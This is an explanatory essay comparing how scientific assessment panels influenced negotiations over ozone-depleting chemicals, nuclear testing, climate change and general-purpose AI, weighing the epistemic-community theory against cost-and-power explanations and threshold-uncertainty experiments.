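# How scientific assessment panels have shaped contested technology negotiations: ozone, nuclear testing, climate and AI

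## What scientific assessment panels do, and the four negotiations compared here

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write to inform a decision by governments. An assessment panel is the standing or temporary group that produces it. Since the 1950s, governments have asked panels for help negotiating over technologies that some states wanted to restrict and others wanted to keep: chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nuclear test explosions, the burning of fossil fuels and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The panels take up years of expert time and governments keep asking for more of them, but scholars still disagree about whether the panels change what states do.

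### How an assessment differs from research, advice and lobbying

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means only that an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. Because an assessment must be public, a science adviser's private memo to a minister does not count.

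Their definition leaves room for panels that do new research, but common usage is narrower. Kowarsch (2014), in *What are scientific assessments?*, reprints guidance from an agricultural assessment hosted by the UN Environment Programme, under which most of the data should already be public and peer-reviewed, though the experts may fill gaps and rerun existing models. A research paper usually has a handful of authors at most, often from one discipline, and takes less than a year. According to Kowarsch, a large assessment usually has more than a hundred authors, often takes four to seven years, and always has a political mandate. A literature review is closer to an assessment, but it is written for other scientists, and its author can leave personal judgement unstated. Assessors have to identify their judgements as such and say how sure they are, but they need to cover only enough to deal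 with the main range of uncertainty.

Assessment is harder to separate from advice. An adviser recommends a course of action, while assessors are supposed to reason in "if…then" form and leave the choice to governments. Kowarsch compares assessors to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In practice, panels also give advice. The technology panel of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, examines countries' requests for exemptions from the controls, and it can hardly do that without advising. The scientists who met over nuclear testing in 1958 went further and designed a control system.

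Scientific assessment differs from lobbying mostly in procedure. A lobbyist may present only the evidence that suits a client, while assessors must also present the evidence on the other side, and outside reviewers check whether they have. Kowarsch concedes that every assessment involves value judgements, so a panel can follow all the rules and still favour one side.

### The four negotiations

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams because these gases react with almost nothing. For the same reason, CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the resulting ClO releases the chlorine when it meets a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many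 thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. In the mid-1980s the United States and several allies wanted deep cuts in CFCs, the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and developing countries wanted room to increase their use. International teams of scientists reviewed the evidence before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Three permanent panels followed in 1989, on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. Governments have tightened the protocol repeatedly, and every member state of the UN has joined it.

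Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both send waves through rock that distant seismometers can record. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. Seismologists can see this difference in a strong signal, but a weak one is lost in the background tremor of the ground, among the many thousands of small earthquakes that happen every year. The smallest event a monitoring network can reliably detect is its detection threshold, and telling an explosion from an earthquake takes a stronger signal than that. The United States and Britain wanted on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union saw them as cover for spying. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958, a 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, and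 a Group of Scientific Experts took up the seismology in 1976. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all tests, but it has not entered into force.

Carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas from fossil fuels, accumulates. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit each year, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The build-up therefore continues even if emissions stop growing. Warming depends mainly on the total emitted over time, so states have long argued about the share emitted by countries that industrialised early and about who should pay. Their expert body on climate is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Governments agreed a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but the concentration of carbon dioxide is still rising.

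General-purpose AI means systems that can perform many different tasks. Developers train a large model on text, images and computer code, and the same model can translate a letter, write software or explain a laboratory procedure. Developers don't program these abilities individually, so they discover some of them only by testing the model after training. A model that helps defenders find security holes can also help attackers. States disagree about how serious the risks are, whether the law should bind the companies, which forum should decide, and how poorer countries should get a share of the benefits. Two expert bodies work on the subject. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025.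 Neither serves a treaty, and no global treaty limits general-purpose AI.

### Who asks, who writes and who receives

| Body | Who commissions it | Who picks its members | Who approves its text | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels (from 1989) | The parties to the treaty | Parties endorse the co-chairs, who recruit many of the other experts | The experts themselves | The parties to the treaty |
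| Conference of Experts (1958) | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | The eight governments that took part | The experts, by agreement between the two blocs | The governments, then the test-ban talks that opened that autumn |
| Group of Scientific Experts (from 1976) | The Geneva disarmament conference | Governments | The group, by consensus | The same conference |
| IPCC (from 1988) | Its member governments | Its elected bureau, mainly from government nominations | Authors write; governments approve the summary line by line | Member governments and the climate convention |
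| International AI Safety Report (from 2023) | Governments at the AI summits; Britain runs the secretariat | The chair picks the writers; states nominate an advisory panel | The chair and the writers | Governments at the AI summits |
| UN scientific panel on AI (from 2025) | The UN General Assembly | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints | The panel | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting |

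Of the four cases, ozone ties scientific assessment most closely to the treaty. According to *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026), a paper by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, Article 6 calls for an assessment at least every four years as the basis for judging the treaty's controls. The parties set the questions for each round. For the science volume, the co-chairs, steering committee, lead authors, review editors and invited reviewers settle the key messages at one meeting. The panels have finished nine rounds since 1991, and a tenth is due at the end of 2026. Only six of the 66 people the Secretariat counts at the science panel's review meeting come from the developing countries that the treaty treats separately.

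The IPCC is further removed from policy decisions than the ozone panels are. Clark and colleagues noted in 2006 that it had become a main source for the climate convention although the two had no formal tie. According to the US National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, an official policymaking body backs the ozone assessments, while the IPCC's sponsors have no direct decision-making power. The IPCC and the ozone assessments divide their subjects in much the same way, with one group covering what is happening and why, another the consequences, and another what people could do about it. The test-ban bodies fit the definition of an assessment least well. Governments chose the experts as national delegations, and the later group did new research by running trials of its own monitoring methods.

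By the committee's reasoning, the AI bodies should be compared with the ozone panels carefully. Where governments have not yet identified their choices, an assessment may be able to show only that a problem is serious. A panel can settle a disputed question only if the science allows a clear answer and some body with the issue on its agenda is waiting for it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol are such a body. A dialogue or summit that cannot write binding rules is a much weaker one, and would be however good the AI panels were.

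### Four kinds of influence

An assessment has influenced a state if the state's position, treaty commitment or policy changed in a way it would not have without the assessment. This can happen in four ways, and a panel may succeed in one without the others.

A scientific assessment panel can put an issue on the agenda, so governments start to negotiate over something they had left to scientists. The usual example is a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, where climate scientists reviewed the evidence on greenhouse gases. The National Academies committee credits the meeting's report with bringing climate change into policy debate.

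A panel's findings can change a state's position in talks already under way. This is what people usually mean when they ask whether science matters, and it is the hardest effect to prove, because governments change their minds for many reasons and seldom announce the real one. New findings can also make agreement less likely by giving a government grounds to withdraw from terms it had been ready to accept.

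A scientific assessment panel can supply terms that negotiators write into a treaty, such as a list of substances, a way of comparing their effects, or the layout of a monitoring network. Governments that have decided to act for other reasons still need these terms, so a panel can shape much of a treaty's text without persuading any government to sign it.

A scientific assessment can lead governments to tighten a treaty later. The Montreal Protocol makes this unusually easy because its parties can put stricter controls on substances it already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all parties without new ratification.

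Some assessments achieve none of this. An assessment is sidelined when governments receive it but leave it out of the decision it was meant to inform. It becomes politicized when governments or interest groups fight over its content, timing, membership or standing to influence the policy outcome.

Clark and colleagues began with much the same test, whether governments adopted policies they would not otherwise have adopted, but found it too narrow. Because environmental assessments often work slowly and indirectly, the team also counted changes in who takes part in a debate, what they believe and how they frame the problem. This broader test catches effects the narrow one misses, but it makes failure hard to identify, since almost any large report changes how some people talk about a problem. The narrow test is better for judging whether panels change what states do, provided it allows for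 influence that takes years to show.

### Telling influence from coincidence

The order of events rules out some claims about a panel's influence. The Ozone Trends Panel, which reanalysed the ozone measurements, announced its results in March 1988, six months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. It cannot have prompted them to negotiate the protocol, though it may well have helped to tighten it later. The National Academies committee nevertheless names the panel, along with the Villach report, as an assessment that raised a problem on the agenda by showing how serious it was.

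Dates can also hide an assessment's influence. Clark and colleagues concluded that in almost every case they had been wrong to concentrate on the reports. Influence came through the long process around a report, in which scientists and officials argue, explain and learn from one another. An official who sat through the drafting may have changed position months before publication, and a historian who goes by the publication date would count the change as coincidence.

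Cables, minutes and internal memoranda can show whether a finding reached the people who decided, and whether they used it in private. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a minister who has already decided on grounds of cost may still cite the science. Memoirs fall somewhere in between. Much of the early writing on assessments came from people who had run or used them, and Clark and colleagues complained that independent analysts had tested few of its lessons. Access to records also varies across the four negotiations. Historians can read many government papers from 1958, but most of the equivalent papers on AI are still closed.

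Comparing similar cases comes closest to an experiment. Researchers can study how different states responded to the same assessment. Frank Biermann did this in the volume that Clark and colleagues introduce, and found that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in rich countries. Researchers can also follow one region over time. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the politics around them changed, and less because of the assessments themselves. Liliana Andonova compared Poland with Bulgaria and attributed their different responses to how experts had carried out the assessments. The two findings on Eastern Europe point to different causes, and both come from a project that chose its cases to develop ideas and left the testing to later scholars. The ozone, test-ban, climate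 and AI talks all had expert bodies, so comparing them can show which panels coincided with states changing their positions, but not how the talks would have gone without a panel.

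## The view that expert agreement changes what states want

Many theories of international cooperation assume that governments already know what they want and ask how they bargain for it. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, argued that this is the wrong starting point for technical problems. A trade minister who has never heard of stratospheric chlorine has no settled view of the national interest in it. Someone has to explain what is at stake, and whoever does can influence what the government comes to want. Haas called the people best placed to do this an epistemic community.

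### Who counts as an epistemic community

An epistemic community is a network of professionals whom others recognise as experts on an issue and whose knowledge officials need. In Haas's definition, its members share values that give them a reason to act on the problem. They agree on what causes it and therefore on which policies would help. They also accept the same tests of what counts as knowledge and work on a common policy project. Where a field relies on mathematical models, Haas suggested checking whether members' models use the same key variables and equations.

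Members of an epistemic community share both values and causal beliefs, which sets them apart from other groups. Economists in general share methods but disagree about what policy is for, so Haas treated them as a profession. Keynesians, however, might qualify as an epistemic community. Members of an interest group want the same thing but need not agree about causes, so the group can keep lobbying after the evidence turns against it. Haas wrote that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined its causal beliefs.

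An epistemic community is different from an assessment panel. Its members may sit on a panel, draft the background papers or brief the diplomats who receive the report, but a panel can also include experts who agree only on the chemistry. Assessors are supposed to leave the choice of policy to governments, while the experts Haas describes want a particular kind of policy. If he is right, some of a panel's influence may come from commitments that its rules require members to set aside.

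### From uncertainty to a new national interest

The process begins with scientific uncertainty. Diplomats are used to guessing what other governments intend, but they are much less able to judge how a gas behaves miles above the ground, or what will happen in fifty years if they do nothing. Haas thought it often takes a crisis to make officials see how little they understand, and that scientists sometimes cause the crisis by publishing a finding. Officials then have unusually little to go on except advice, because leaders can't easily tell who their allies are or which position will help them keep power, and the usual procedures may stop working.

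Haas recognised that officials seek expert advice for different reasons. Some want to know what causes what, or who would gain and lose from a ban. Others want support for a policy they have already chosen, and somebody to share the blame if it fails. He argued that even experts whom officials bring in for political reasons may push policy towards goals the officials never had in mind.

Experts interpret the evidence for governments. They rule out some options as unworkable, which can matter as much as the final choice because officials seldom search for every alternative. They may also point out a stake the government had overlooked. For example, a health ministry that learns the CFCs in refrigerators could lead to more skin cancer has a reason to care about coolants, which it had previously left to the industry ministry.

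The experts then take posts in regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and their names recur on the delegation lists of intergovernmental meetings. According to Haas, this is how their influence lasts, because ideas "would be sterile without carriers". Once an institution has absorbed a way of thinking, cooperation may continue even after the powerful states that first pushed for it can no longer compel others.

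A change in what one state wants also changes the situation of the others. This is central to Haas's own case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the UN Environment Programme and the US State Department. He argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers affected both the timing and the strictness of CFC controls, a claim that depends on the order of events around the 1987 ozone treaty. He put most weight on their influence over the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Once those two changed their positions, other governments and firms faced different choices.

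That step depends less on persuasion than the earlier ones. A government that accepted controls because it expected DuPont to sell substitutes might have learned nothing new about ozone. The experts would still have influenced its decision, but only indirectly, and a historian could learn little about the reasons for it from what its officials believed about ozone.

In Haas's theory, expert agreement can also make states want less cooperation. He cites the international talks on commodity agreements, through which governments hoped to steady the prices of raw materials. New knowledge led to a consensus that the participants would not gain jointly from cooperating, and the effort collapsed.

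### What the theory predicts

The special issue applied these ideas to trade, money, food aid, whaling and arms control as well as ozone. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, summarises several of the cases. Governments did not discuss services as a part of trade until experts on services did. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis argued that these experts persuaded governments to bring services into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, and that their influence faded once they had succeeded. This is probably the collection's clearest example of experts changing what states want, because the governments had at first preferred protection.

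The arms control case is messier. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that a group of American experts played a key role in spreading the ideas behind nuclear arms control, and Cross connects the group with the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. The group was national, and Adler described it as several factions with common ground against their rivals. If such factions qualify, the definition's requirement of shared values and causal beliefs is less strict than it appears.

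To test whether experts influenced policy, Haas proposed comparing countries where the expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing each country's policy before, during and after that activity. If his theory is right, states whose experts have good access to ministers will act earlier than similar states whose experts have little. The content of policy will reflect what the experts believe, even where a powerful industry wants something else. Where experts are split, politics will decide, as Haas said it usually had.

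Several findings would count against this view. A state without such experts might adopt the same policy just as early. Cabinet papers might show that ministers settled on a position first and then looked for scientists who agreed. Or advisers might change their advice whenever the government changed, with no new evidence to explain it.

States that receive the same evidence and respond differently are harder to interpret. Haas acknowledged that there are many examples, and he thought the outcome depends partly on whether experts gain bureaucratic power. That is plausible, but researchers need to establish how well placed a state's experts were before looking at the result. Otherwise, they can explain any state's failure to move by saying its experts were badly placed. Biermann's finding that global assessments had little influence in India is similarly ambiguous, because weak connections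 between Indian experts and the assessments would explain it, but so would different national interests.

### Dimitrov's narrower claim

In 2003 the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov compared environmental problems to see which kinds of scientific knowledge matter when states try to form a regime, a set of agreed international rules. He distinguished information about a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences. His cases included ozone, where states built a regime, and deforestation, where they failed to agree on a treaty.

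He found that reliable information about consequences across borders mattered greatly, and other scientific knowledge far less. When governments negotiated over CFCs, scientists were still arguing about how much ozone had disappeared and why, but they agreed that a thinner layer would let more ultraviolet light through, no matter which country had released the gas. Experts on forests could estimate how fast they were shrinking and name many of the causes, but could not say reliably how much one country's clearing harmed others.

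A government needs information about a problem's cross-border effects to work out what it loses when other states do nothing. Without it, even a severe, well-understood problem can seem like another country's concern.

This narrows Haas's claim. Haas made shared causal beliefs a defining feature of his communities, but in Dimitrov's comparison agreement about causes did not separate success from failure. Experts could agree on most of a subject and still leave governments with no reason to negotiate. The mechanism also differs, because a minister who learns that foreign emissions will cause skin cancer at home does not have to adopt the scientists' values or goals. The minister already wanted a healthy population and now sees that a treaty would help. This can fairly be called a change in the national interest, although it is more a new judgment about means than a change of goals.

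Dimitrov also found that political power does not easily explain the state of knowledge. This supports Haas against the common suspicion that strong states get the findings they want from the research they fund. But the comparison covers only a small number of environmental problems, and it can't show whether the same is true of weapons or AI, where governments and companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

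### Objections and replies

Critics ask whether anyone can separate the experts' influence from that of the officials who chose them. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* charts the membership as Haas saw it. The chart includes Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who first warned about CFCs, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. Benedick led the American delegation in the ozone talks. The community's influence on American policy was therefore partly the influence of American officials.

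Haas can reply that membership depends on beliefs, whatever a person's job, and that one should expect to find members inside a ministry if he is right. Cross also argues that governments and epistemic communities often work in synergy. Haas's reply is consistent, but it requires researchers to show that the officials got their beliefs from the scientists and that other people in the same posts would have acted differently. Haas recommended tracing beliefs through early publications, testimony to legislatures and interviews, and using counterfactual reasoning. Early publications are the best of these sources because nobody can revise them after a treaty succeeds.

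Experts may also bring the politics of their own society with them. Haas accepted that social conditions affect technical advice, but he denied that they affect every expert in the same way or permanently. His best example is the corporate atmospheric scientists in the ozone case, who stood by their findings even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. Later evidence supports his view less. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their left–right values and national context influenced the policies they preferred. The two findings are compatible, because scientists may agree about a reaction and still disagree about regulation, but an epistemic community needs agreement on both.

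David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that Haas's followers take experts' access to decision makers for granted and overlook rivals who may be more convincing. James Sebenius, writing in the same 1992 issue as Haas, said that experts who share a belief are at first only a natural coalition, and that to win they have to bargain for allies like everybody else. Karen Litfin has criticised Haas's account of the ozone talks, arguing that participants framed the knowledge to suit their purposes. Cross answers the point about access by treating influence as a matter of degree, so that even a small effect on a highly controversial policy is significant. Cross also expects cohesive groups to do better than divided ones.

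Rival groups of experts are harder for Haas's theory to explain. Dunlop studied the disputes over growth hormones in cattle and a biotech product that raises milk yields. Experts in Europe and the United States read the same evidence differently, and policymakers used their readings to justify opposite policies. A defender of Haas can say that his theory applies only where experts agree, but that limit weakens it somewhat, because a government that dislikes a consensus can find and promote dissenters.

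Researchers have tested the theory less than its fame suggests. Dunlop counted 638 works that cite Haas's introduction and found that few identify a community by the four things its members are supposed to share. Most use the term "epistemic community" for any group of experts who give advice. Cross complains that later scholars mostly wrote single case studies when the theory needed comparisons. Anthony Zito, who studied the European Union's acid rain policy, admitted that he had chosen an easy test of the theory. Even in that case, he concluded that experts are most likely to have influence early, before anyone knows what a change of policy will cost.

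## The view that costs and power decide and panels follow

If Zito is right, costs may explain most of what happens once governments know them. On this view, a government compares what a treaty would save its citizens with what it would cost them, and signs if the saving is larger. Powerful states can change this calculation for weaker ones by offering money or threatening their trade. A panel may give ministers a respectable way to justify the outcome, but governments with the same interests would have reached much the same result without one.

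### Ten identical countries

Suppose ten identical countries are each deciding whether to cut their emissions of some gas. A cut costs a country 100 and brings it benefits of 150, whatever the others do. Every country gains 50 by cutting, so all ten cut without a treaty. They might sign one anyway, and it would look like a success, but emissions would have fallen just as far without it.

Now suppose that each cut brings 30 to each of the ten countries. If all ten cut, each receives 300, pays 100 and keeps 200. But a country that cuts alone pays 100 and gets 30 back, so no country will cut alone. A country also does better by not cutting when the other nine cut, because it keeps 270 instead of 200. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they use the term "free rider" for a country that lets the others pay.

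No world government can force a state to sign a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore used two models to study what treaties can achieve if they have to be self-enforcing, so that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Both models indicated that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

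The ten countries show why. Suppose that treaty members cut only when it benefits them as a group. Three members would not cut, because each cut costs 100 and brings the three of them only 90. Four members would, because each cut brings the four of them 120, which leaves each member 20 ahead. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 20, so it stays. A fifth country has no reason to join, since it gains 120 outside without cutting and would gain only 50 inside. The treaty stops at four members, and the ten countries together gain 800, instead of the 2,000 they would gain if all ten cut.

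One reason to expect large states to lead is that they receive more of the benefit from their own cuts. If four of the ten states merged, the new state would make all four cuts without a treaty, because it would pay 400 and get back 480. The other six would still free ride. In the mid-1970s, the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use.

Large states can also punish free riders. If all ten countries are in the treaty, one of them would gain 70 by leaving, so it will stay if the others would respond with trade restrictions that cost it more than 70. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty would also have to enforce participation and compliance, though he warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In this account,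 as long as every country knows its own costs and benefits, none needs a panel to persuade it.

### What the two treaties were worth to the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to ozone and climate. The United States led the push for deep cuts in CFCs while the European Community resisted, and the two reversed roles on climate. Ronald Reagan, a Republican not known for protecting the environment, ratified the Montreal Protocol with the Senate's unanimous approval. In 1997, when Bill Clinton was president and Al Gore vice president, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Neither party loyalty nor a general American attitude to environmental treaties can explain both votes.

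Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributed the difference to what each treaty seemed to offer Americans. His ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the time of the treaty, and his Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
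| Montreal cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

*Billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.*

On ozone, the United States was in the position of the countries whose own cut brings them 150, but it still had good reason to want a treaty. Sunstein reports projections that the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the protocol.

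On these figures, the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied, which made the treaty worse for it than a prisoner's dilemma. Developing countries had no obligations, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Some countries that signed gave up little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when they had already fallen to 70 per cent of that. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 8 per cent when it had already cut them by 10 per cent because East German industry had collapsed.

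The ozone comparison is robust. Sunstein grants that EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, but even if it had overstated the benefits of acting alone fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The Kyoto figures are less certain. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates ran from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and Sunstein accepts that modest changes in the assumptions could raise the benefits dramatically. Their book also came out in 2000, three years after the Senate voted, so their numbers cannot have prompted the vote. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense that costs were high and benefits low. That is plausible, but the table only describes the senators' judgement and does not show where it came from.

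Magraw (2008), who headed the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss, and how much more countries have to do about it. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it hardly damages the interest-based view, which depends on cost, because a problem that involves nearly every part of the economy costs more to solve.

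### Testing the view on CFCs

Sunstein started from two outcomes he already knew. A better test would predict governments' positions from their circumstances. *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, by the political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, proposes doing this from a country's ecological vulnerability and its cost of cutting pollution. Vulnerable countries with low costs should be "pushers" for strict rules, and less vulnerable countries with high costs should be "draggers". Vulnerable countries with high costs are "intermediates", and those with low vulnerability and low costs are "bystanders".

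Many countries' positions in the ozone talks fitted the classification, but those of two important countries did not. West Germany should have been a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end. People who think experts matter can point out that these two governments' changes of position most need explaining. The classification can explain them if the cost of cutting CFCs fell during the talks, and American industry's change of position suggests that it may have. But then the prediction depends on when costs are measured, and the right time may be clear only afterwards.

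The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler asked whether countries' early CFC cuts went beyond self-interest. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in cuts during the late 1980s. They suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The same method gave a different result for a European agreement on sulphur emissions, so it does not find self-interest in every case. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, again concluded that the CFC cuts were consistent with Nash behaviour, in which each country does what suits it best given what the others are doing.

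Murdoch and Sandler's finding has not held up well. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of their emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the data, and that these estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme. The gap-filling seems to have created a false link between income and cuts, and Wagner rejected the simple relationship they had found after using the UN data. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, had already compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

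Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their data were the right ones because policymakers at the time could respond only to the information they had. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that it matters who produces the figures if governments act on them whether or not they are correct.

### What a panel could change

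Even if governments act only out of self-interest, a panel can still change their estimates of the benefit or cost, or their certainty about where a danger begins.

In the example where each cut brings 30 to every country, a panel might find that the benefit is much larger. If the new figure is 110, every country cuts alone. If it is 90, no country cuts alone, although the benefit has tripled. A moderate increase can even reduce the number of countries that cut. At 60, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the self-enforcing treaty shrinks from four members to two. That result depends on the simple rule for membership, but it shows that alarming findings need not produce more cooperation.

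New information about cost works the same way. If a technical panel shows that a cut costs 25 rather than 100, each country gains by cutting, because the 30 it gets back is more than the cut costs. The ozone panel's estimates of the cost of CFC substitutes may well have had this effect.

The third possibility depends on there being a threshold, a level of pollution beyond which something disastrous happens. If every country knows where the threshold is, each can see that failing to do its share will lead to disaster. A country then no longer benefits from free riding, provided it trusts the others to do their share. The countries now have a coordination problem, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on.

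### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying chips, the players made non-binding proposals for the group total and non-binding pledges of their own contributions. The instructions did not mention climate.

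Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached it, and in each of the other two a single player had badly broken a pledge. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them succeeded. Their success is not very surprising, because a fair share of 15 chips cost €6, less than the smallest possible loss.

For ten more groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it at the end. These groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine were certain to miss the threshold, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of reaching it. Groups that were unsure of both the threshold and the loss did about as badly. Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher group totals than the others, but most then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

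The payoffs explain the collapse. When the threshold may be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. If the range runs only from 145 to 155, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, so the buyer gets €1.55 for €1. The buyer at least breaks even if 15/*d* + 0.05 is at least 1, where *d* is the width of the range, which makes the break-even width about 15.8 chips.

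In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for this dividing line with 500 students and the same payoffs.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
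| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 to 20, as the theory predicted. A panel that narrowed the range from 100 to 30 would therefore have made great scientific progress without changing the outcome.

Governments meet repeatedly, and the science improves between meetings. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 to contribute towards a group target and would lose 90 per cent of whatever they kept if the group missed it. Groups that knew the target was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 per cent chance. Other groups started with the wide range and received a surprise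 warning halfway through that narrowed it. Those told the target was between $84 and $156 had a 38 per cent chance, no better than without a warning. Those told it was between $108 and $132 had a 61 per cent chance, though with ten groups of each kind the improvement could have been luck.

Even groups that know the target for certain may miss it if it is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a newer experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell found that every group reached a known target that required half of its money, but only 64 per cent did so when the target required three-quarters.

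These games are good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the theory, and the sharp break at the predicted width is impressive, but they are weak evidence about how precise a climate panel would have to be. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the payoffs in a game to those of real countries. The players were equals, unlike states, and none had to satisfy voters or an oil industry. They also knew the odds exactly and believed the loss would follow, which is much of what governments argue about. States also don't always need a known threshold. In 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use without one, and the gains to the United States and the trade restrictions may have been enough.

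### Interests made of estimates

Defenders of expert influence can accept nearly all of this and still object that nobody observes a national interest directly. The $3,575 billion in Sunstein's table started from a forecast of how much ozone CFCs would destroy. Analysts used that forecast to estimate more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, put a money value on the deaths, and discounted it because most of them lay far in the future. Atmospheric scientists and medical researchers supplied the early steps, and economists the later ones.

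The later steps, such as choosing a discount rate, can matter as much as the science. A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst marks down a benefit for each year of delay. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit of $1 million a century from now counts as about $138,000 today, and at 5 per cent as about $7,600. Sunstein notes that the analysts in the ozone case chose a relatively low rate.

Economic estimates seem to have affected the Reagan administration's decision to lead the international effort to control CFCs. EPA wanted strict controls, and the White House budget office was sceptical. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break", because it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational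 Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also concluded that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision.

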